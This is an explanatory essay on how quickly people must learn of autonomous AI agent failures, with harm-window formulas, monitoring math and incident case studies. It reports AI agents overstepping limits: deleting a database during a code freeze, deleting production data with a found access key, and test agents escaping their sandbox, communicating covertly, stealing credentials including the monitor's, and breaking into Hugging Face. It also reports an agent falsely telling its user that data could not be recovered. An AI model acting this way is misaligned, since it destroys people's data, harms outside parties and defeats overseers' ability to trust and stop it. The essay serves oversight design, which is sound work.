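# How quickly humans must learn of autonomous agent failures for oversight to work

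## The steps between an agent's failure and a human correction

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that carries out typed commands), a browser or a payment system. One uninterrupted stretch of its work on a task is called a run, and a run can last for hours with nobody watching. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judges it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a diligent supervisor who learns of a failure only after the damage is permanent has achieved very little. Effective oversight therefore depends largely on how soon people can learn of a failure and intervene.

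### One night's failure

In a hypothetical case, a retailer has an agent tidy the addresses in its customer database overnight. At 02:00 the agent opens a file with an extra row, which puts it off by one line, and it starts writing each customer's address under the next customer's name at 100 records a minute. Nothing crashes. At 02:40 a checking program flags that about 4,000 customers' addresses have changed since 02:00, and it calls the engineer on duty, who is asleep. A later call wakes her at 03:05, and she acknowledges the warning.

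She needs fifteen minutes to understand the problem, because the agent logged success throughout. She takes five more to decide whether to halt the job or let it finish the file, and another five to log in and cut off the agent's access to the database, which stops the changes at 03:30. Restoring the 9,000 addresses takes until mid-morning, and is possible only because the database keeps the earlier versions of the last 12,000 records changed. If the agent had kept running, its new changes would have started to displace the stored original addresses at 04:00, and nobody could have recovered those.

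| Delay | Runs from | Until | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection latency | Onset: the agent's first wrong action | A person, a monitor or the agent itself recognises the failure | 40 minutes |
| Notification latency | Detection | A person with authority to act has received the warning | 25 minutes |
| Response time | Receipt of the warning | The agent stops or someone corrects it | 25 minutes |
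| Total delay | Onset | The agent stops or someone corrects it | 90 minutes |
| Harm window | Onset | The damage exceeds what the operator can tolerate or undo | 120 minutes |

Oversight works for a given failure only if the total delay is shorter than the harm window:

detection latency + notification latency + response time < harm window

Here the delays total 40 + 25 + 25 = 90 minutes, which is less than 120, so the retailer had half an hour to spare. If the engineer had slept until 03:40 and then worked just as fast, she would have stopped the agent at 04:05, which would have been too late, even with the same checking program. Because the delays add up, a minute lost to a silenced phone matters as much as a minute lost to a slow detector. The delays also vary from night to night, so an average total of 90 minutes offers little reassurance if the total reaches three hours one night in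 five.

Onset is the first wrong action, whether or not anyone could have seen it then, and a long time can pass before there is any visible sign of it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a real error similar to the address error, from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The programming languages Python and MATLAB count from zero and one respectively, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label on a video by one frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. An operator who measures from the first alert will leave out the time between the wrong action and that alert.

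Notification, for its part, ends when a person has the warning, and a phone buzzing beside a sleeper does not meet that test. Acknowledgement is the first evidence the company has that the message got through. Repair falls outside the total delay, but it does a lot to fix the harm window, since damage that someone can cheaply undo leaves more time. The window also belongs to the failure and not to the agent. If the same agent had emailed customers one another's addresses, the window would have closed with the first message. (Working out its length from how fast harm grows is a subject of its own.)

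A warning sign sometimes comes before the wrong action, as when an agent writes down a bad plan and then carries it out. Gaube and colleagues point out that the time between such a cue and the potential failure limits how timely an intervention can be. A supervisor who catches the plan can start responding before the harm window opens, rather than losing part of it while waiting for damage to show.

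### Monitors and their alerts

The checking program in the example is a monitor. A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions or written reasoning and flags problems. Live monitoring does this during the run rather than from the record afterwards. A monitor raises an alert when it finds something suspicious enough. An alert raised when nothing is wrong is a false alarm, and precision is the share of alerts that are about real failures.

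Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 runs in a night and ten of them go wrong. The monitor raises 40 alerts, of which eight concern failing runs, so its precision is 20 percent. The other 32 alerts are false alarms, and the monitor missed two failures, which may be found more slowly or never. If a person needs 20 minutes to dismiss each false alarm, the night's false alarms take more than ten and a half hours to clear, and a real warning may be waiting in the same queue. Poor precision therefore adds to notification latency and response time, even when the monitor raises alerts instantly.

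Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which an observer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. Escalation means handing a matter from an agent or monitor to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. Someone has to choose the escalation threshold, the level of suspicion or risk at which a matter goes to a human. A low threshold brings earlier warnings and more false alarms. An operator can also set up an automatic pause, which stops the agent without any human decision, for example when an alert goes unanswered. In the retailer's case, a rule that paused the agent ten minutes after an unacknowledged alert would have ended the damage at 02:50.

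Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. When an agent runs unattended, software does most of the monitoring, and the person who can assess and decide is somewhere else and may be asleep. Notifying that person is therefore a separate stage.

### Before, during and after the action

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists three ways people can oversee an agent: approving actions beforehand ("in the loop"), monitoring the run ("on the loop") and reviewing actions later in batches. It recommends matching these to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. Because the two "loop" phrases are now used loosely, it helps to follow Baum and Laux (2026), who distinguish them in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* by the human's causal role. A human in the loop makes a contribution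 that the decision requires, while a human on the loop stands outside the main chain of events and can prevent or change its result. An agent therefore cannot act until an approver answers, but it carries on if a supervisor doesn't.

When an action needs approval, the harm window has not opened while the request waits. The relevant delay is the approver's response time, which leaves work idle. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a way to reduce that idle work. The software traces which planned actions depend on the held one, suspends only those, and checks them against current data once the answer arrives. Approval is the natural choice for irreversible actions, where the harm window is close to zero. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may not help against such actions when they are consequential.

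But an approver can catch only the problems that the request shows. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. The retailer's engineer could reasonably have approved "tidy the addresses" at ten in the evening. Nor can anyone approve every step of a long run, and doing so would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

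All three delays count in full when a human supervises the agent during its run. Radical Compliance's *Keeping Humans in the AI Loop* quotes guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, that calls this stage "the critical window" in which an operator can still intervene before a system's output takes effect. That description fits a system that recommends an action and waits, but an agent's output often takes effect as soon as it uses a tool. The supervisor is then too late to prevent the first action and must work quickly to limit the damage from later ones.

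When people review an agent's logs afterwards, detection latency depends on the review schedule. If someone reads the logs at 09:00 each morning, nobody can notice a 02:00 failure for seven hours. If the reviewer also has the authority to act, notification takes almost no time, but the reviewer may still need a long time to understand what happened. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents, answered one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an ordinary pace.

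Later review finds problems that live supervision misses. In the biology laboratory, an agent was supposed to compute the average speed of each fly in a group and then average those speeds. It used a single fly to represent the group instead, and its answer happened to fall within the permitted error. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result. This kind of review suits slow or reversible damage and helps prevent the next failure, but it is a poor defence on its own against fast damage.

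Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reactive oversight of agents is close to its limits. They imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she checks each item, she gains little by delegating the work; if she looks at overall patterns now and then, she learns of some harms only after they have built up. They want her to do more of the overseeing in advance, by writing down the rules and values the agent must work within and the conditions under which it must call her. This seems right as far as it goes, and settling the rules beforehand should also speed up decisions when something goes wrong. But Baum and colleagues present anticipatory and reactive oversight as complements, and when one of those conditions is met, a person still has to hear of it and act before the harm window closes.

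### What "meaningful" adds

Laws and guidelines often call for "meaningful" or "effective" human oversight, which excludes a person who is present but cannot change anything. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, contrasts meaningful oversight with "a token gesture" and looks for someone with the authority and competence to alter the decision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats the two adjectives as synonyms and gives a fuller definition. The overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to choose an action and follow it through, and intentions that fit the role.

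A practical check of oversight is whether the person has the information, authority, means and time to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues do not list time as a condition for oversight, but they include the lack of it among the things that undermine their conditions. A few seconds may be too little to understand a warning, and an override available for only a split second gives no real power. Passi and Singh do make timely intervention a component of oversight, alongside knowledge, observation and control. They add that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

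The retailer's engineer passes the test, but she would fail it if she could read the database and had no permission to cut off the agent. She would have had the information at 03:20 but would have had to wake someone else to act on it. Under the definitions above, notification latency would have kept running until the warning reached someone with authority to act. Her oversight would look the same on the organisation chart. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in that position, who are better placed to absorb the blame than to prevent the harm. Even someone with every permission may check too little once a system has worked well for months, a tendency known as automation complacency.

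### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law already requires much of this, at least on paper. The AI Act's *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

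Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify how quickly humans must learn of a failure. It requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions helping overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". This is sensible because the law covers both exam marking and power grids, and no single time limit would suit both. But an operator could install a working stop button, train its staff and still learn of every failure a day late, and it could not work out from the article's wording alone how much too late that was.

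The article does not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Many agents will fall outside the high-risk class, probably including one that tidies a shop's address list.

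More detail may come from technical standards. Once the EU has formally adopted a standard for the Act, the law presumes that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding requirements. The German standards body DIN published a draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and took public comments until 7 October. Its table of contents includes a clause headed "Reaction timeframe" and another on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. By late October, only one of the requested high-risk standards had appeared in final form, and it dealt with quality management, so for now the operator has to derive the deadline from the harm.

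## Working out the deadline from how fast harm grows

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups, offered a starting point in its September 2025 report, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*. It said that how robust an agent's failure detection needs to be should depend on three factors: the stakes of the agent's actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design allows, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. An agent that sends payments and picks its own tools therefore needs closer monitoring than one that writes web pages in a test environment.

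The ranking is sensible, but the Partnership's summary of it gives no times, rates or thresholds. An operator can learn from it that a payments agent needs fast detection, but not whether "fast" means ten seconds or an hour. To get a number, the operator lists what the agent can do, sorts those actions by how the harm grows, decides how much loss is tolerable, and calculates the longest total delay that keeps the loss below that level.

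### From a list of actions to a number of minutes

The list should cover everything the agent is able to do, which is usually more than its task requires. That includes whatever it could do with any password or access key within its reach. The actions then fall into four groups:

| How harm grows | Example | Longest acceptable total delay |
|---|---|---|
| Complete at once | Deleting a database, emailing a customer list | Any delay if the loss is tolerable; otherwise none is short enough |
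| Steady | Writing 100 wrong addresses a minute | The tolerable loss divided by the rate |
| Accelerating | Saving a wrong figure that other agents copy | Shorter than the early losses suggest |
| Hidden until used | Saving a wrong price list overnight | The time until first use, plus whatever the harm after that allows |

Each business decides how much loss it can tolerate, and the answer depends partly on how often failures happen. A company that can absorb one loss of $3,000 may not accept two a week, which would cost it $312,000 a year. For some harms, such as publishing medical records, it may not tolerate even one failure.

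A simple formula covers harm that is complete at once, harm that grows steadily, and mixtures of the two:

harm(D) = h0 + rD

Here h0 is the loss done at once, r is the loss per unit of time and D is the total delay. If the operator can tolerate a loss of H, the longest acceptable delay is:

D = (H − h0) / r

The loss can be in any unit. For the retailer's address error, h0 is zero, r is 100 records a minute and H is the 12,000 records whose earlier versions the database keeps. That gives a harm window of 120 minutes.

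Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop and performs one action every 4 seconds, or 900 an hour. It saves a misread refund rule to its notes. The note costs nothing, so h0 is zero, but from then on 2 percent of the agent's actions send $500 to a customer who isn't owed it. The shop then loses $9,000 an hour through 18 bad refunds. If it can tolerate a loss of $3,000, it has 20 minutes to find out and stop the agent. If ten copies of the agent work from the same notes, the shop loses $90,000 an hour and has two minutes.

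Any loss at the outset shortens the deadline. If the failure had begun with a mistaken refund of $1,200, the shop would have had $1,800 of its tolerance left, which would last 12 minutes. If the refund had been $3,500, the formula would give a negative number, meaning that no notification would be fast enough. A person would have to approve the action before the agent took it.

### Dividing the 20 minutes

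The shop should start with the stage it can shorten least, which is usually the human response. Suppose it allows ten minutes for someone to understand the warning, decide and stop the agent, and three minutes for the warning to reach that person. If it then keeps two minutes in reserve, five are left for detection. (The retailer's engineer needed 25 minutes for the response alone, so she would have missed this deadline even with instant detection.)

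In five minutes, the agent makes 1.5 bad refunds on average, and if they occur at random there is a 22 percent chance that it makes none. In that case, a monitor that looks only for wrong payments would have nothing to find. To catch the failure reliably within five minutes, the monitor would have to detect that the agent had misread the rule.

The 20-minute deadline is also based on an average. The agent makes an average of six bad refunds in 20 minutes, costing $3,000, but the chance of seven or more is about 39 percent. To stay within $3,000 in 19 failures out of 20, a shop has to stop the agent within about 11 minutes, and the ten-minute response takes nearly all of that time. An automatic pause would probably help more here than a faster engineer.

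### Checks at intervals

Many operators check an agent's work at intervals, which adds a delay. If checks take place every T minutes, the time between the start of a failure and the next check can be anywhere from almost zero to almost T minutes. If the failure is equally likely to start at any moment between checks, the average is T/2 minutes. The time the check itself takes adds to this delay.

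The longest possible wait for detection should fit within the deadline. A team that has five minutes to detect a failure might decide to check every ten, since the average wait is then five, but half of its failures would go undetected for longer than that. These figures also assume that every check finds the failure. If each check finds it only 80% of the time, and misses are independent, the average wait for checks T minutes apart rises from T/2 to 3T/4, and the wait has no upper limit. Misses may well not be independent, because a check that overlooks a certain kind of error once is likely to overlook it again.

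Reviewing an agent's work after the run is equivalent to checking it at a very long interval. If a run lasts ten hours and someone reviews it within 30 minutes of its end, a failure in the first minute can go unseen for 10.5 hours. The refund agent would lose $90,000 by the end of the run. The loss would then stop growing, but the half hour before the review would still count against any time limit on undoing the damage.

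Shorter runs reduce the harm from a failure. If the refund agent had to stop for review after every 300 actions, each run would last 20 minutes, and a failure would cost $3,000 or less on average even if nobody watched the run.

### When harm speeds up or stays hidden

The loss per minute can grow over time. If an agent saves a wrong figure to a shared file and other agents build on it, the loss might start at $100 and double every ten minutes. It would then reach $3,000 after about 49 minutes, and an operator who could tolerate twice as much would gain only ten more minutes. Over the first ten minutes, the loss would grow by an average of $10 a minute. An operator who assumed that this rate would continue would set the deadline at almost five hours. When the pattern of growth is unknown, it is safer to use the highest rate the agent could reach in the formula.

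In theory, hidden harm leaves more time to respond. If an agent saves a wrong price list at 22:00 and the shop opens at 08:00, correcting it overnight prevents the whole loss. But no customers will complain during those ten hours, so the shop has to look for the error itself.

The trading firm Knight Capital had a hidden software fault that became extremely expensive once triggered. Its order router used no AI model, but like many agents, it acted faster than people could follow. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in an *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). In late July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, which kept a disused program with a defect. If run, the program would no longer stop sending orders once it had bought or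 sold enough.

When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, customers' orders set off the old program. The router turned 212 incoming orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The loss averages roughly $10 million a minute, although Knight realised it afterwards, on the shares it had accumulated.

Knight had the evidence it needed 89 minutes before the market opened and the 4 million trades began. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff automated emails that identified the router and the error, 97 of them before the open. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Someone who read the first email at nine o'clock would still have had half an hour to disconnect the router.

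After the opening, no realistic human response would have kept the losses small. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. It ended the 45 minutes with net positions worth about $6.65 billion, and at that average pace a $2 million position takes less than a second to build. Only an automatic control could have enforced the limit, and Knight had not connected the account to one. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

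Knight's response also made things worse. Its staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still connected, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the old program too. The formula assumes that responding does no harm, but here the response raised r. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router before diagnosing the problem would have shortened the response time and avoided that mistake.

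### When the harm is complete at once

Some harm is over before anyone could plausibly react. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. That harm grew steadily, but a supervisor who stopped the agent after a minute would already have lost more than half of the files.

The best-known case is from July 2025, when an agent from Replit, which makes software-building tools, deleted a company database. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an app. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. In the formula, r was close to zero and h0 was the whole database, so even an alert one second after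 the deletion would have come too late to prevent the harm.

Lemkin could still recover the data, but the agent told him that this was impossible, and he at first believed it. He then tried a rollback anyway and got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback covering database changes. The harm window was still open, but the agent's false statement nearly persuaded him not to use it. An operator should therefore find out what can be undone before anything goes wrong, and from a source other than the agent.

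A similar failure hit PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything. The deletion erased the production database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

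Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, about as fast as anyone could ask for. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether the data was recoverable. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent a Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and calendars while people arrived at their counters to collect cars.

Railway later recovered everything. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume from the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The same deletion sent through the programming interface, which agents tend to use, took effect immediately. Another customer had already lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee explained that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard.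 After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to every deletion.

So the same action by the same company had a harm window of either two days or zero, depending on how the command arrived. This is a problem for any fixed list of reversible and irreversible actions. The Partnership on AI's list, for example, classes deleting data as irreversible and acting through other companies' interfaces as reversible, with conditions. The PocketOS deletion fits both categories because it removed data through another company's interface.

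### Sorting actions by what it takes to undo them

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies actions more finely, by what recovery would take, and suggests how much freedom the agent should have.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changed | Act freely |
| Restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen altered | Act, then notify |
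| Compensable | A further action with an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

Notification deadlines matter most for restorable actions and for compensable ones within a budget, because the agent takes these actions before a person finds out about them. The policy requires a human decision before any action in the two most serious classes.

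Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can use, labelling 62 percent as having no effect and 21 percent as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched, and nearly all the others came out more severe. An operator who is unsure should probably pick the more severe class.

An agent with access to a dangerous tool may rarely use it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's own model classified only 0.8 percent of almost a million sampled tool calls as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls in a night would still take about four irreversible actions. It would be reasonable to ask a person to approve those four actions, but not all 500 calls.

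### Buying more time, and how that fails

If a deadline is too short for people to meet, an operator can try to lengthen the harm window instead of speeding people up. Abdelwahab states the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway's delayed deletion is a good example. For 48 hours the data is only marked for removal, so a person who hears of the mistake the next morning can still reverse it.

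However, the time limit has to exceed the total delay. Replit now keeps seven days of history for a live database by default, and customers can choose anything from six hours to 28 days, or switch the history off. Suppose a customer picks six hours and reviews a ten-hour run half an hour after it ends. The customer can then no longer use the history to reverse damage from the first four and a half hours.

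Backups work on the same principle but are often out of date or destroyed along with the original, and PocketOS had both problems. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the ability to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed state. PocketOS failed the second because it had to wait for Railway. An email to the wrong person fails the third, even if the sender has perfect records. That is why *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for a safer agent design, combines automatic snapshots before destructive actions with human approval for irreversible actions that reach outside the system.

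Staging means letting the agent work on a copy and moving the results into live use only after someone has checked them. The harm window stays closed until then, provided the copy is separate from the live system. SaaStr had assumed that the preview and live versions of its app used different databases, but they shared one. PocketOS had a separate test environment, but its agent got out of it with a key that someone had left in a file.

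Spending limits cap the loss. If the refund agent cannot pay out more than $3,000 without approval, the shop no longer needs a 20-minute deadline to protect its money. The limit must stop the agent automatically, which Knight's did not, and cover all copies of the agent together. It does not prevent other kinds of harm, such as an agent sending a thousand customers the wrong advice.

Sometimes an operator cannot restore the earlier state but can make up for the damage, such as by cancelling a mistaken order. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system, Planarian, that records a compensating action for each change an agent makes in other systems and replays those actions when someone orders a rollback. This works only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. A seller may refuse the cancellation or may already have shipped the goods. Repeating a step that appeared to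 fail is also risky because the agent pays twice if the first payment did go through.

Such mechanisms are also uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memories and run persistently, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Even fewer could undo effects outside the agent's own system, such as a payment.

Harm keeps growing even when there is a complete backup, because other people carry on working after the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else change a different paragraph, and then restored the original. This erased the second person's work in all four test files. Merging the versions saved that work, but when both edits fell on the same line, the merging program left the conflict for a person to settle. They also found that removing a database table the agent had created deleted a row someone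 had since added. The longer a failure goes unnoticed, the more later work there is to lose or sort out by hand, so the operator should set r above zero even for damage that looks fully reversible.

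## Measuring how long agent failures have gone unnoticed

PocketOS knew within ten minutes that its database was gone, because a missing database is hard to overlook. But an agent that leaves everything running can misbehave for weeks before anyone notices. In the best-documented example, from July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Both companies have published timelines, which show how long each stage took and separate the periods when nobody knew from those when somebody knew but the agents continued.

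### Four times to look for

To measure the delays in an incident, investigators need to know when the failure began, when it was detected, when staff received the warning and when the agent stopped. They usually find the start of the failure last, by working backwards from the alert through the agent's log. The times of detection and receipt come from the monitoring tool, the on-call system or messages between staff. The agent's last recorded action is better evidence of when it stopped than the order to halt it, because an order can take hours to carry out.

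All times should be in one time zone, and any time that wasn't recorded exactly should be given as a range. Suppose agents gained administrator rights at 20:15 on 26 June, and the records show only that an alert followed on 27 June. The delay was then between about 4 and 28 hours, and recording it as "one day" would hide that the longest possible delay is about seven times the shortest.

The investigator also has to choose which wrong action to measure from. One failure often leads to another, and a company that measures only from the last one will make the delay look shorter than it was. Reporting several intervals, with the starting point of each, is safer.

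### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another, and it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many agents looked for the answers instead of working them out. They left each other notes on an internal server that supplied software packages. Some eventually reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions.

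OpenAI published the main chronology in a technical report in August 2026. All times are in UTC.

| Time | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, an internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Gained administrator rights on the package server | |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
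| 4 July, late | Overloaded the package server until it failed | |
| 5 July, 19:50 | | Responders opened a security incident and took the server offline later that day |
| 6 July, 01:16 | | A rebuilt server came online |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained internal data from a Hugging Face machine for the first time | |
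| 19 July, 12:03 | Made unusual requests inside OpenAI's own systems | The monitoring tool raised the decisive alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in |

Detection took about 11.5 days from the internet access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July, or about 8.3 days from the first exposure of a Hugging Face machine. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert, so the response made up only 2 percent of the total delay since 8 July.

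In the chronology, the agents took 76.5 hours to get from the internet to the first data on a Hugging Face machine, so OpenAI had to stop them within that time to protect Hugging Face. With a response as slow as the one on 19 July, it had to detect the failure within 71 hours. Detection took 276 hours, so even an immediate response would have made no difference to Hugging Face.

It was partly luck that the failure was detected even after 276 hours. The alert was about the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI describes that activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had not acted on those systems that day, the runs would have continued until something else exposed them.

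METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July.

### Between the alert and the stop

The alert on 19 July came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI gives the times of the alert and the first stops, but not when a person first read the alert. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 5 hours 34 minutes between the alert and the first stops passed before someone read it. The delay could be due to a sleeping engineer, a long investigation or a slow decision, and each has a different remedy.

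Within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert, the agents had stolen more credentials and read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. After just under four hours, they had full control of a machine that their test environment ran on. They created an administrator account at 16:48 and took over parts of the test's equipment around 17:00. At 17:34, one agent solved a challenge in the way OpenAI had intended, and three minutes later responders began stopping the runs.

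The damage was still growing when people stepped in, and their first actions did not end it. Responders deleted the agents' new administrator account at 00:55 the next morning, almost 13 hours after the alert. OpenAI blocked new launches of the test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It then found one more version and shut that down on 29 July. The response took ten days if it is counted as ending only with that last shutdown. An operator with many copies of an agent should decide in advance which of these events counts as "stopped".

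The response to the server failure on 5 July was about as quick as the one on 19 July. Responders opened the incident at 19:50, and the rebuilt server was running 5 hours 26 minutes later. So OpenAI's staff could act within hours once they took a problem seriously, but it had taken them weeks to start doing so.

### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

Oversight failed at different stages with the May observation and the June alert, and better detection would not have fixed either failure. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* groups the two together as warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

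In late May, people inside OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. In the terms used for the retailer's database, detection latency was close to zero for the internet access and about two weeks for the message board, whose first post dates from 12 May. OpenAI states that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response were still not aware of the message board or of what it meant. Notification latency was therefore at least 41 days. The company does not explain where the information stopped. The message board may have seemed like a curiosity of one training run, of interest to researchers but not to the security team.

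On 27 June, within 28 hours of the agents gaining administrator rights, an alert reached people who could respond. The responders understood much of it, since they connected it with ExploitGym and with agents using the package server to communicate and to move through the network. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but one plausible explanation is that an attack looks normal in a test where agents are supposed to attack things. The agents continued for about another week, until they overloaded the server and broke it.

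Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but that finding also seems not to have reached the leaders in charge, who did not know about it a week later. Each group investigated the evidence it had, and nobody compared the May observation with the June alert.

On 5 and 6 July, staff quickly removed the agents' access, closed the weakness and reported it to the software's maker. But they treated the episode as a server security problem, and the agents' tendency to look for ways out remained. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again within about a day. This suggests that stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough to save Hugging Face. It would have gained two weeks before the first exposure, but that would have helped only if someone had used the time to work out why the agents were behaving that way.

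Only the period from 8 to 19 July was mainly a failure to detect. OpenAI later found that a monitor it has since deployed would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in. The company also concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and it has since set time limits for notifying staff. A better monitor would probably have helped in July, but in May and June it would only have added to the warnings people already had.

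### What Hugging Face noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. On Thursday 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intrusion "earlier this week" by an autonomous agent that had moved through its systems over a weekend. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's fuller account of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access.

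Hugging Face's total delay, measured from the first exposure to that point, was 57 hours 36 minutes. If it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", it did so on the Monday, so detection probably took more than 40 of those hours. The two companies' timelines start at different moments. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins with an action at 02:28 on 9 July, when the agents were still working through other companies' systems. Measuring from then would almost double the delay, but the added hours would not reflect Hugging Face's own defences.

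Fifty-eight hours was much less time than OpenAI took, but still too long to contain the damage. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face cut them off about 46 hours after the first command. About two thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions it later recovered took place on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

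According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security software reacted during the attack, but their alerts did not get the priority they should have had, and nobody combined them into one picture in time. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that it had to connect "thousands of low-signal events across several systems". Most of the agents' attempts failed, and the noise from those failures hid the attempts that worked. Software that uses a language model to sort security signals eventually connected the events.

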